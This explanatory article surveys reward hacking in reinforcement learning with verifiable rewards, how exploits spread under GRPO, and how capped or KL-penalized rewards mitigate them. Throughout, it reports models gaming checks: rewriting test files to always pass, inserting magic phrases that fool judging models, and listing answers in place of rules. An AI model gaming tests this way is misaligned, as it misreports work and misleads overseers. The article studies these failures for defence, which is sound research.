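# Capped, pessimistic and uncertainty-penalized rewards in training on verifiable tasks

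## How a verifier's verdict becomes a training reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks where an automatic check, called the verifier, can score the result, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programs that must pass tests. The model writes responses, the verifier scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a recipe for training open language models, introduced the name. Earlier reinforcement learning from human feedback used a reward model, a neural network that learns to predict which responses people prefer. RLVR replaces the reward model with a verification function. DeepSeek popularized the approach with its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and most open reasoning models now rely on it, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey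 of 58 studies of verifier errors.

The reward takes little compute and needs no human labels. The verifier, which is a program or sometimes another language model, makes mistakes that a model in training can learn to exploit, although many researchers assumed the reward would be hard to game. One response is reward reshaping, which changes how the trainer turns a verdict into a reward and leaves the task and the checks as they are.

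### From prompt to update

A round of RLVR begins with a prompt, such as a mathematics problem, and a reference answer withheld from the model. The policy (the model in training, viewed as a probability distribution over responses) samples a group of responses to the prompt. The verifier compares each response with the reference and returns a verdict. In the simplest mapping, a pass becomes a reward of 1 and a fail becomes 0. The algorithm then compares each response's reward with the others in its group and adjusts the model's weights accordingly.

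A common algorithm for the last two steps is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced for its DeepSeek-Math model. Older methods train a separate network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) explains, and uses the group itself as the yardstick. Each response gets a group-relative advantage:

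*A* = (*r* − *m*) / (*s* + ε)

Here *r* is the response's reward, *m* and *s* are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A positive advantage raises the probability of the response and a negative one lowers it.

The update works token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). For each token, the algorithm computes ρ, the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability at sampling time. It then maximizes the smaller of ρ*A* and the same product with ρ held between 1 − *c* and 1 + *c*. With *c* = 0.2, once the probability of a token in a successful response has risen by 20%, raising it further no longer increases the objective, which limits how far a single batch moves the policy. Every token in a response has the same advantage *A*, so if a program passes its tests because of one dishonest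 line, the update reinforces that line along with the rest of the program.

Two properties of the formula matter for reshaping rewards. Equal rewards within a group give equal advantages, and if all the rewards in a group are the same, every advantage is zero, as *MGE-PO* (2026), a paper on mathematical reasoning, notes. The formula also subtracts the average reward and divides by the spread, so the advantages stay the same when a constant is added to every reward and barely change when every reward is multiplied by the same positive number.

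### Wrong verdicts and exploits

The true reward is the score a response would get if the verifier measured exactly what its designers intended. A false positive is a wrong response that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct response that it rejects. Whether a response counts as correct depends on what the designers intended. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the designers want valid reasoning as well as the right answer, a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive.

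Answer checkers produce both false negatives and false positives. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers without changing their mathematical meaning and tested them on four widely used checker configurations, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Many of the wrong rejections had trivial causes, such as a period added after an expression that the checker otherwise accepted. One checker also produced a false positive because it allowed numerical differences of up to one part in 10,000. It accepted 10,001 when the correct answer was 10,000, but rejected off-by-one answers when the correct number was smaller.

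An exploit is a way of responding that the verifier rewards even though the model has not done the task as intended. Not every false positive offers an exploit. Gupta and Joshi distinguish random errors, which occur regardless of the response's features, from systematic errors, which depend on some feature of the text, such as a certain word or layout. A policy can learn to exploit only systematic errors, and only if it produces the triggering feature often enough for training to reinforce it. The tolerance error above is systematic, but it isn't much of a shortcut because the model's answer must still be within one of the correct answer. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) describes a more usable exploit. The verifier there rewarded a correct answer placed between special tags, and the model learned to give the answer early, without the detailed reasoning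 the designers wanted.

When unit tests check a model's work, the model can sometimes cheat by editing the test file. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a small environment. The model receives some numbers and a target and must write an arithmetic expression that uses each number once and equals the target. Given 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 26, an honest solution is 3 × 7 + 5. The model can edit both `solution.py`, which holds the numbers, the target and a blank for the expression, and `test.py`, which checks the result. It can therefore also pass by changing the target to 15 and writing 3 + 5 + 7, or by making the test return "true" for any expression. The training reward is 1 in all three cases. The true reward, which the researchers compute from the original numbers and target and don't use in training, is 1 only for the honest solution. They count a response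 as reward hacking when its training reward is 1 and its true reward is 0, and the models they trained cheated in both ways.

Tests can also reject correct solutions. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi review, 61.9% of the tests that a language model wrote to repair weak test suites rejected the known correct fix.

A judging model is a language model that reads the question, the reference answer and the response and replies yes or no. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered a weakness in such judges when a policy in training began to produce only phrases such as "Thought process:", which the judge kept accepting. They then tested such phrases on a range of judges. On a set of questions from many subjects, the open model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer 67.0% of the time and a lone colon 49.2% of the time. Claude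 4's worst rate on the same questions was 4.1%. A learned verifier can also err mainly by rejecting correct responses. In one study in the survey, AceMath-7B-RM, a model that scores mathematical solutions, wrongly accepted only 2.0% of incorrect responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

Agents were still cheating in late 2026. In the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security startup Gray Swan launched in December, agents cheated on ordinary tasks in 0.8% of runs with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% with Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen, averaged over 25 scenarios. For *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments with six frontier models and told agents that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted. In the first round, before seeing any teammate's work, 33% of the agents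 cheated.

### One exploit in a group of eight

Suppose the policy samples eight responses to a programming prompt. Two are honest solutions that pass, one is an exploit that passes, and five are honest attempts that fail. The rewards are three 1s and five 0s, so the average is 3/8 = 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.484. A pass gets (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ +1.29 and a failure gets (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ −0.77. The table's last column shows what the same group would receive if the verifier caught the exploit.

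| Responses | True reward | Training reward | Advantage | Advantage if the verifier rejected the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 honest solutions | 1 | 1 | +1.29 | +1.73 |
| 1 exploit | 0 | 1 | +1.29 | −0.58 |
| 5 failed attempts | 0 | 0 | −0.77 | −0.58 |

The update reinforces the exploit exactly as strongly as each honest solution that passed. But the exploit has a higher average advantage as a strategy, at +1.29, while the seven honest responses average about −0.18 because most of them failed. A harder prompt widens the gap. If the exploit had been the only pass in the group, its advantage would have been about +2.65.

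One variant of the algorithm, Dr. GRPO, computes the advantage without dividing by the standard deviation, which here gives +0.625 to every pass and −0.375 to every failure. The exploit still receives the same advantage as the honest solutions. Gupta and Joshi make the general point that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

### Where a designer can intervene

A designer who wants to stop this can change the task, the verifier, or the mapping from verdict to reward.

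Changing the task can remove the opportunity to exploit the reward. Countdown-Code would lose its loopholes if the model could write only the expression and had no access to the rest of the two files. This approach can work very well where it is feasible. In one study of tool-using agents, covered by the survey, hardening the environment cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% and left task success unchanged.

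Changing the verifier means adding tests, fixing the parser or retraining the judge. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a judge on 20,000 extra examples, each containing only the opening sentence of a solution and labeled "no". Its false positives on their list of empty phrases fell to nearly zero. Such repairs fix known flaws and sometimes similar ones. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers hardened judges against the tokens known to fool them, then searched for new ones. The new tokens still produced false-positive rates of 8.75% to 31%.

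Changing the mapping is reward reshaping. Its attraction is that it might restrain an exploit that nobody has yet identified, since the designer doesn't have to know what the exploit looks like. Its handicap is that it has to work with whatever verdicts the existing checks supply. Four families of method recur in the literature:

- A cap sets an upper limit on the reward that a response, a step or a whole episode can earn.
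- A pessimistic reward scores a response by the lowest, or a deliberately low, estimate among several verifiers.
- An uncertainty penalty subtracts an amount from the reward when the verdict is doubtful.
- A KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, charges the policy for its statistical distance from a fixed reference model, usually the starting point of training.

### Removing an incentive and slowing an exploit

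All four changes can make an exploit rarer at a given point in training, so seeing fewer exploits during training does not by itself show whether the danger has been removed or only delayed. It is more useful to compare the exploit's reward after the change with the reward for the best honest response available to the model.

A method removes the incentive if the exploit now earns strictly less than that honest response. A tie is not enough because, as in the group of eight, the update favors neither response when their rewards are equal, and the exploit may well be the more reliable of the two. If the exploit still earns as much or more, it remains a best response, and a method that makes it harder to reach only delays it. For example, halving the size of every update would make the exploit spread more slowly, but it would still earn 1. Delay can be useful because the run may end, or somebody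 may notice the exploit, before it spreads, but how much it helps depends on when the run stops.

The same penalty can remove the incentive to exploit on easy problems and leave it in place on hard ones, because the honest reward available to the model depends on how often it can solve the problem. Suppose a method cuts the exploit's reward from 1 to 0.4. On a problem that the model can reliably solve, the honest solution earns 1, which is more than the exploit. On a problem that it cannot solve at all, every honest attempt earns 0 and the exploit still earns 0.4. If honest attempts succeed one time in four, they average 0.25, and the exploit earns more until the model's success rate reaches 40%.

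Exploits also seem to be most common on hard problems. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted detectable loopholes in text games and raised the difficulty in five steps, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle. For most of the models and games, the share of runs in which the model used a loophole rose with each step. They tested finished models without training them further, so the result doesn't show how quickly an exploit would spread during training. Still, it suggests that a reshaped reward needs checking on problems the model mostly fails, where honest attempts receive the least reward.

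## How an exploit spreads during training

Some faulty verifiers only slow a model's learning, while others teach it to produce wrong responses that the verifier accepts. In the second case, the model's true reward stalls or falls while its training reward keeps rising. The outcome depends more on whether the errors follow a pattern that the model can learn to reproduce than on the verifier's error rate at the start of training, which does not reliably distinguish the two cases.

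### Random errors

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out what happens when a verifier errs at random. They considered one prompt and sorted the model's responses into correct and wrong. If *p* is the probability that a response is wrong, the log-odds are *z* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Training changes *z*, and a small change in *z* changes *p* by *p*(1 − *p*) times as much.

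The update multiplies each response's advantage by the amount that a rise in *z* would add to the logarithm of that response's probability. This amount is 1 − *p* for a wrong response and −*p* for a correct one. Since wrong responses turn up with probability *p* and correct ones with probability 1 − *p*, the average push on *z* is *p*(1 − *p*)(*A*<sub>wrong</sub> − *A*<sub>correct</sub>), where the two *A*s are the average advantages of wrong and correct responses. Translating the push on *z* into a change in *p* brings in the factor *p*(1 − *p*) a second time:

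d*p*/d*t* = −η [*p*(1 − *p*)]² (*A*<sub>correct</sub> − *A*<sub>wrong</sub>)

Here *t* is training time and η is the learning rate. So far the equation holds for any reward. To add the verifier's errors, let TPR (the true-positive rate) be the probability that it accepts a correct response and FPR (the false-positive rate) the probability that it accepts a wrong one. The average reward is *q* = (1 − *p*)TPR + *p* FPR, and the standard deviation of the rewards is σ = √(*q*(1 − *q*)). A correct response then has an average advantage of (TPR − *q*)/σ and a wrong one (FPR − *q*)/σ. Subtracting one from the other removes *q* and leaves

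d*p*/d*t* = −η (*J*/σ) *p*²(1 − *p*)², with *J* = TPR − FPR

*J* is Youden's index, a standard measure of how well a test separates two groups. Everything else on the right-hand side is positive, so the sign of *J* alone determines whether the share of wrong responses grows or shrinks. When *J* is above zero, the share shrinks toward zero. When *J* is zero, the verifier accepts correct and wrong responses equally often, and the policy drifts without improving. When *J* is below zero, wrong responses come to dominate.

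For example, suppose 75% of responses are wrong, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct responses and 20% of wrong ones. Then *J* = 0.7, *q* = 0.375 and σ ≈ 0.484, so the advantage gap between correct and wrong responses is about 1.45. A perfect verifier would give a gap of 1 / 0.433 ≈ 2.31. Training with the faulty verifier is therefore about 63% as fast. Rad and colleagues describe this as "rate, not fate", because training still moves in the same direction and toward the same end point.

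Training can still take a long time to remove wrong responses. If the verifier never rejects a correct response, the share of wrong responses eventually falls in proportion to 1/*t*², where *t* is training time, so removing nine tenths of the remaining errors takes a run about three times as long. If the verifier rejects some correct responses, the share falls in proportion to 1/*t*, and the same improvement takes a run ten times as long.

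To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open model, to write Python programs and corrupted the test verdicts at random. Accuracy on new problems rose when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative. Training covered the data only twice, and in that time the runs with corrupted verdicts did not reach the accuracy achieved with clean ones. In the figures that Gupta and Joshi collect, the model scored 20.8 with clean verdicts. At *J* = 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

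Other experiments with random errors mostly agree. In one that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a mathematics test, against 75.85% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%, even though *J* was 0.4, for which the equation predicts only slower learning. The equation also leaves out the KL penalty, which can make the policy converge below full accuracy.

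The more serious limitation is that Rad and colleagues assume errors do not depend on what the model writes. They give every wrong response the same chance of acceptance, so the model has nothing to exploit.

### Errors the model can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) dropped this assumption in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They gave models sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can solve exactly, and deliberately built random and systematic errors into the verifier. Because they also had the exact answers, they could track the true reward throughout.

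They trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps, with 64 fresh problems per step and four responses to each. The table gives the percentage of correct responses on 500 new problems after training. Before training, the models scored 20.6% and 16.2% at the sampling temperature used in training.

| Verifier during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
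| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects correct answers that contain a common formula bracket | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors only delayed learning, as Rad and colleagues predict. Systematic false negatives also only delayed it, because the models learned to avoid whatever triggered them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every response in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo confused the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. Both models then learned arithmetic.

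Systematic false positives did lasting damage. One verifier accepted any answer within 10% of the correct one. For the sum above, whose answer is 79.637, it would accept anything from about 71.7 to 87.6. By about step 50, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer (a false-positive rate close to 1). Almost every response in a group then earned 1, so the advantages were almost all zero and learning stalled. Egashira and colleagues call this a plateau, where true reward rises but stops short of the level a correct verifier would give.

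Rad and colleagues' equation can account for a plateau if the error rates are allowed to change during training. The verifier in that case never rejects a correct answer, so TPR is 1, and *J* falls toward zero as FPR approaches 1. The equation cannot account for the "python" result. The "python" verifier also accepts every correct answer, so *J* equals 1 − FPR and can never become negative. The equation therefore predicts learning or, at worst, drift, but accuracy fell from about 20% to almost nothing. It treats all wrong responses alike, although the verifier always accepts those with the magic word.

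### Why "python" did more harm than "Certainly"

Both words earned full reward, and a model could in principle add either one to a correct solution. With "Certainly", the models opened with the word and then worked through the sum, mostly correctly. With "python", they changed their whole way of responding, writing Python-like code that nothing executed and then making up its output. In one example, the made-up result for the sum above was −33.054.

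Egashira and colleagues measure the difference with what they call conditional advantage. Take all the responses that contain a trigger *t*, and average the advantages that a perfect verifier would have given them:

*C*(*t*) = (1 / |*S<sub>t</sub>*|) Σ *A*\*(*y*), summed over the responses *y* in *S<sub>t</sub>*

*S<sub>t</sub>* is the set of responses containing the trigger, |*S<sub>t</sub>*| is the size of that set, and *A*\* is the advantage computed from true rewards. In the earlier group of eight, a correct response has a true advantage of +1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. A trigger that appears in one correct and one wrong response therefore has a conditional advantage of about +0.58, while one that appears only in wrong responses has −0.58. A positive value means responses with the trigger tend to be better than average, so a model that learns to produce them keeps some of its ability.

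To see how well this predicts the outcome, the researchers trained OLMo 51 more times, each time with a verifier that accepted any response containing a particular three-word phrase. They chose phrases that already appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's responses. Four of them show the pattern:

| Phrase | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
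|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus, whether they were common or fairly rare at the start. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse if they were common at the start and did little harm if they were rare. When the phrase was "Reason step by", which comes from the prompt, the model ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" appeared with wrong answers about as often as "Reason step by" did, but the model stopped using it and learned arithmetic almost as well as with a correct verifier.

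Training can go worse even when the verifier starts with a lower error rate. When the researchers halved the range of tolerated answers, so that the verifier accepted only overestimates or only underestimates, it made fewer errors at first. But training went worse than with the full range, especially for OLMo, probably because the reward pushed answers to one side.

The main results held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, but depended more on the starting model. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so it was never rewarded for the word and learned as if the verifier were correct. The same model mostly collapsed under the tolerance error, which had only caused plateaus in the two base models. It could already produce nearly correct answers, so it had little incentive to produce exact ones.

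### Exploits that models found for themselves

The researchers planted the errors in those experiments, but models have also found and amplified weaknesses in verifiers that nobody had rigged to accept a particular word.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) uses logic puzzles about trains. The model sees descriptions of several trains, each labeled eastbound or westbound, and must write a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The verifier checks only whether the rule gives the right label to each train in the puzzle. A model can therefore skip the reasoning and list the answers, such as "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is westbound". To catch this, the researchers test the same response on a copy of the puzzle with renamed trains and cars, where a real rule still works but a list of the old names fails.

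Researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with the original check and one with the renamed puzzles. Under the original check, the model's scores on the two tests rose together until about step 250, so a run stopped at step 200 would have shown no sign of a problem. After that, the training reward kept climbing while the score on renamed puzzles leveled off. By step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points, against a maximum reward of 10. The copy trained on renamed puzzles never developed a gap. Since nothing else differed between the runs, the weak check caused the shortcut.

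Longer training seems to have had a similar effect on a released model. OLMo-3 32B took no shortcuts on 1,000 of these puzzles, while OLMo-3.1 32B, which had the same setup but more reinforcement learning, took 13. Shortcuts were also more common on harder puzzles. Across all the models Helff and colleagues tested, 40 came from the ten easier levels and 458 from the ten harder ones. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, took the shortcut on 184 of the 250 puzzles in the hardest tier.

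The empty phrases that fool judging models are an even simpler exploit. Zhao and colleagues discovered them while training Qwen2.5-7B to answer general questions, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as judge. Despite a small KL penalty, the smaller model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions after training, 94.26% of its responses consisted only of "Thought Process:", and another 3.00% were "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge rated about 90% of these responses correct.

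In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) followed an exploit that took more skill. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and 3 more for passing every test. The models could overwrite the function that ran the tests, though no prompt suggested it.

The models tried to rewrite the tests in many responses from the first step, but most attempts failed because their own programs couldn't pass the new tests. From about step 10 they went back to solving the problems, usually without success. Around step 25 they started rewriting the tests again, this time replacing them with print statements that could not fail, and this exploit became dominant. The same three phases appeared with five random seeds for each model. An early drop in cheating can therefore precede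 a more effective exploit.

By the end of training, Phi-4-mini rewrote the tests on 99.9% of new problems and Llama on 78.9%. The exploit had largely displaced honest problem-solving. When Wu and Tang took away access to the tests, Phi-4-mini solved 1.2% of the problems and Llama 1.9%, while copies trained without that access solved 15.2% and 6.8%, respectively.

In Countdown-Code, an arithmetic environment with an editable test file, whether an exploit spread depended heavily on what the model had already learned. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone, and only two learned to cheat. They then fine-tuned the other six on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini and repeated the reinforcement learning. The researchers had kept every solution that passed the tests, as is common practice, and about 1.2% of these passed by cheating. All six models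 still almost never cheated when reinforcement learning began. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B soon started using the exploit, and their use of it rose to 80% to 90% of responses during training. Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on the same solutions, hardly cheated at all.

The examples also seem to have affected how models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen them, almost always made the test return "true". Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, changed the target number instead.

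### Faulty tests that did little harm

Faulty tests don't always lead to growing exploitation. In a preregistered experiment reported in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained models on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each. These tests accept many wrong programs. For comparison, Zhang trained identical models with about 105 tests per problem.

After 400 steps, the Qwen model trained on the original tests had received 8.37 percentage points more training reward than its counterpart. On new problems scored by the larger test set, it was 0.20 points behind, and the analysis put the likely maximum gap at 0.75 points. The proportion of rewarded programs that were false positives did not grow in this experiment or in 800-step runs with two other models, although the experiment with one of those, a small Llama model, could easily have missed a modest rise.

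This was true even though 45.9% of the rewarded programs on the training problems with known leaks were false positives. Zhang examined all 2,821 false positives from the Qwen runs and judged that nearly half were really wrong and that the rest failed the larger test set for other reasons, such as faulty tests. In about 12% of the groups with a passing program, every passing program was a false positive, so false positives received all the positive advantage.

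The wrong programs had little in common, however. Zhang confirmed 55 wrong programs on the problem that produced the most, and no two were the same. They looked like real attempts with bugs, and the untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake. A bug that passes the tests for one problem doesn't help with the next, so training had no general trick to reinforce. Zhang notes that the result fits Rad and colleagues' theory, since these tests still accept correct programs more often than wrong ones, so *J* is positive. But the theory also predicts that wrong programs will slowly disappear, and they declined in only one of the three models during the 400-step runs.

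Models may not discover a loophole even when they could exploit it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of loophole and hinted at them in the problem descriptions. It trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in many different ways. The models learned to cheat very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for loopholes. Some of the apparent cheating was again code that tried to solve the problem but had bugs that weak tests missed.

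The researchers then fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 kinds of loophole and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS used about 25%, but Qwen used fewer than 5%. EleutherAI suspects that this limited transfer of cheating to new problems explains the slow learning in the earlier runs.

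### What decides the outcome

Rad and colleagues' derivation works for any division of a model's responses into two groups, so it can also compare an exploit with honest attempts. Let *e* be the probability that the model uses the exploit, *g* the exploit's average reward and *s* the average reward of an honest attempt. Then

d*e*/d*t* = η ((*g* − *s*)/σ) *e*²(1 − *e*)²

This equation is a simplification, because *s* changes as the model learns and training on one prompt affects responses to others. *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, discussed later, offers a fuller theory. Still, the equation separates the two factors that recur in the experiments: how often the model already uses the exploit, and how much more reward the exploit receives than honest work.

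If *e* is zero, the exploit cannot grow, however much reward it would earn, as with the Qwen model that never wrote "python". When *e* is small, how fast the exploit spreads depends on *e* squared, so one that starts out twice as common spreads about four times as fast. "Reason step by" was about twice as common as "let me verify" in the untrained OLMo model, which may be why it took over and "let me verify" faded. A few cheating examples in the fine-tuning data can make a similar difference. The number of problems an exploit works on also matters. Every prompt reinforces a trick that works on all of them, whereas each of Zhang's bugs could earn a reward on only one.

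For an exploit that always passes, the gap *g* − *s* is widest on hard problems and closes as the model improves. The outcome of training therefore depends on whether the exploit spreads before the model learns to solve the problems honestly. When Wu and Tang switched to easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never went back to rewriting the tests. Llama, which solved fewer of them, did go back to rewriting the tests.

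Lowering *g* can keep an exploit from spreading. Egashira and colleagues repeated the "python" experiment with a verifier that accepted only some of the wrong answers containing the word. When it accepted 80% of them, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely, and Qwen's accuracy began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, the models did not adopt the exploit and learned almost as well as with a correct verifier, even though the exploit initially earned more than honest attempts, which succeeded about 20% of the time. The exploit probably failed to spread because "python" was still rare when honest accuracy overtook the exploit's reward.

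A change to the reward can also help an exploit spread if it weakens the training signal from honest solutions more than the signal from the exploit. Wu and Tang deliberately created this imbalance by limiting how many correct solutions, out of 256 responses per step, could contribute to the update. They lowered that limit from 50 to 10 over a series of runs. The lower the limit, the sooner both models went back to rewriting the tests.

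## Penalizing distance from the starting model

The KL penalty is older than RLVR and became standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers train the reward model on responses from the starting model. The reward model's scores therefore become less reliable as the policy moves away from the starting model. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed that with a flawed reward model, the true quality of responses began to fall once the policy had moved too far from its starting point (recounted in Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso's *Catastrophic Goodhart*, 2024).

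This reasoning is weaker for RLVR. Nobody fits a test suite to the starting model's responses, so staying close to that model does not make the tests more accurate. The penalty can still suppress exploits that the starting model seldom produces, but it suppresses correct solutions to hard problems, which are also rare, just as strongly.

### The best policy under the penalty

With a KL penalty, training maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence. For one prompt, the objective is

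*F*(π) = Σ π(*y*) *r*(*y*) − β Σ π(*y*) ln(π(*y*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*))

Both sums run over all possible responses *y*. Here π(*y*) and π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*) are the probabilities of *y* under the policy and the reference model, and *r*(*y*) is the reward for *y*. The second sum is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two models are identical and grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that are rare under the reference model.

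*Learning When to Think* (2026), a paper on models that reason about images, finds the best policy with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. Setting the derivative for each response to zero gives

*r*(*y*) − β(ln π(*y*) − ln π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π(*y*) then gives the optimum:

π\*(*y*) = π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

*Z* is the sum of π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) over all responses. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) confirms the result by rewriting the objective *F*(π) as β ln *Z* minus β times the KL divergence of π from π\*, so any policy other than π\* scores lower. The optimum depends only on the ratio of reward to β, so capping the reward for a pass at 0.5 has the same effect as doubling β.

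Dividing the formula for one response, *a*, by the formula for another, *b*, removes *Z*:

π\*(*a*) / π\*(*b*) = [π<sub>ref</sub>(*a*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*b*)] × exp((*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))/β)

If the two rewards are equal, the exponential is 1, so the two responses keep the odds they had in the reference model, whatever the value of β. An undetected exploit earns the same reward as an honest solution, so the penalty cannot change the odds between them.

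As the penalty weight β approaches zero, the policy approaches the starting model restricted to responses the verifier accepts. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls this the filtered model and proves that it is the closest to the starting model of all policies that always pass. Without any penalty, every policy that always passes gets the same score, whether it solves the problems or exploits the verifier.

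### A hard prompt and an easy one

Suppose that on a hard prompt the reference model uses an exploit with probability 0.0001 and finds an honest solution with probability 0.000001. Both pass and earn 1, while failed attempts earn 0. With β = 0.1, a pass multiplies a response's probability by exp(10), about 22,026, before rescaling. The exploit then has a weight of 2.203, the honest solution 0.022 and the failed attempts almost exactly 1. Dividing by their sum, 3.225, gives the exploit 68.3% of the probability and the honest solution 0.68%.

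The table compares this prompt with an easy one where the exploit is equally rare at the start but honest attempts succeed 20% of the time.

| β | Hard prompt: exploit | Hard prompt: honest solution | Easy prompt: exploit | Easy prompt: honest solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 20% |
| 1 | 0.027% | 0.00027% | 0.020% | 40.5% |
| 0.2 | 1.46% | 0.015% | 0.049% | 97.3% |
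| 0.1 | 68.3% | 0.68% | 0.050% | 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 99.0% | 0.99% | 0.050% | 99.9% |

On the hard prompt, the exploit remains 100 times as common as the honest solution in every row. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 makes the exploit much rarer, but only because the model hardly learns to pass. On the easy prompt, honest solutions start out 2,000 times as common as the exploit and stay that way, so even a very weak penalty gives a good result.

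No value of β works for the hard prompt. If the verifier caught the exploit, β would have to be about 0.072 or lower for the optimal policy to solve the problem at least half the time. If the verifier misses the exploit, the optimal policy at β = 0.072 uses the exploit 98% of the time and solves the problem honestly 1% of the time.

At the optimum for β = 0.1, the exploit and the honest solution are both about 6,830 times as likely as they were in the reference model. The penalty therefore subtracts β ln(6,830) ≈ 0.88 from the reward for each, leaving about 0.12. Because the two remain tied, the penalty does not remove the incentive to exploit.

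### What a limit on the reward guarantees

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, *Z* is at least 1, so no response can be more than exp(1/β) times as likely at the optimum as it was in the reference model. That factor is about 148 for β = 0.2 and 22,026 for β = 0.1. Quantilization, which a later section covers, imposes a limit of this kind directly. A designer who knew how rare an exploit was in the reference model could choose β to keep it below a given rate, but the same limit would apply to honest solutions.

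*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) also bounds how far the policy moves during training. If training starts at the reference model and follows the exact gradient, the penalized objective never falls. The penalty therefore cannot exceed the gain in reward, which is at most 1, so the KL divergence cannot exceed 1/β. This limits how much the policy changes but not in which direction, and the bound can be too loose to help. With β = 0.1, it allows a divergence of 10, while the optimum for the hard prompt has a 68% rate of exploitation at a divergence of only 5.7.

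Rewards without an upper limit can be much worse. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso treat the reward as the true reward plus an error and ask how much a policy can gain while staying close to the reference model. The answer depends on how quickly extreme rewards become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value *x* falls more slowly than any exponential function of *x*, and light-tailed otherwise.

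They prove that if the reference model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy can reach any average reward, however high, with a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. The proof picks a high threshold *t* and raises the probability of rewards above it to *c*/*t*. These rare responses add roughly *c* or more to the average. If *P*(*t*) was their original probability, the divergence is approximately

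(*c*/*t*) ln((*c*/*t*) / *P*(*t*))

Suppose *P*(*t*) is 1/*t*³, a heavy tail. With *t* at one million and *c* at 10, the policy gains at least about 10 in average reward at a divergence of only 0.0003. If *P*(*t*) is exp(−*t*), a light tail, the same gain requires a divergence of about 10, and raising the threshold *t* does not reduce that divergence.

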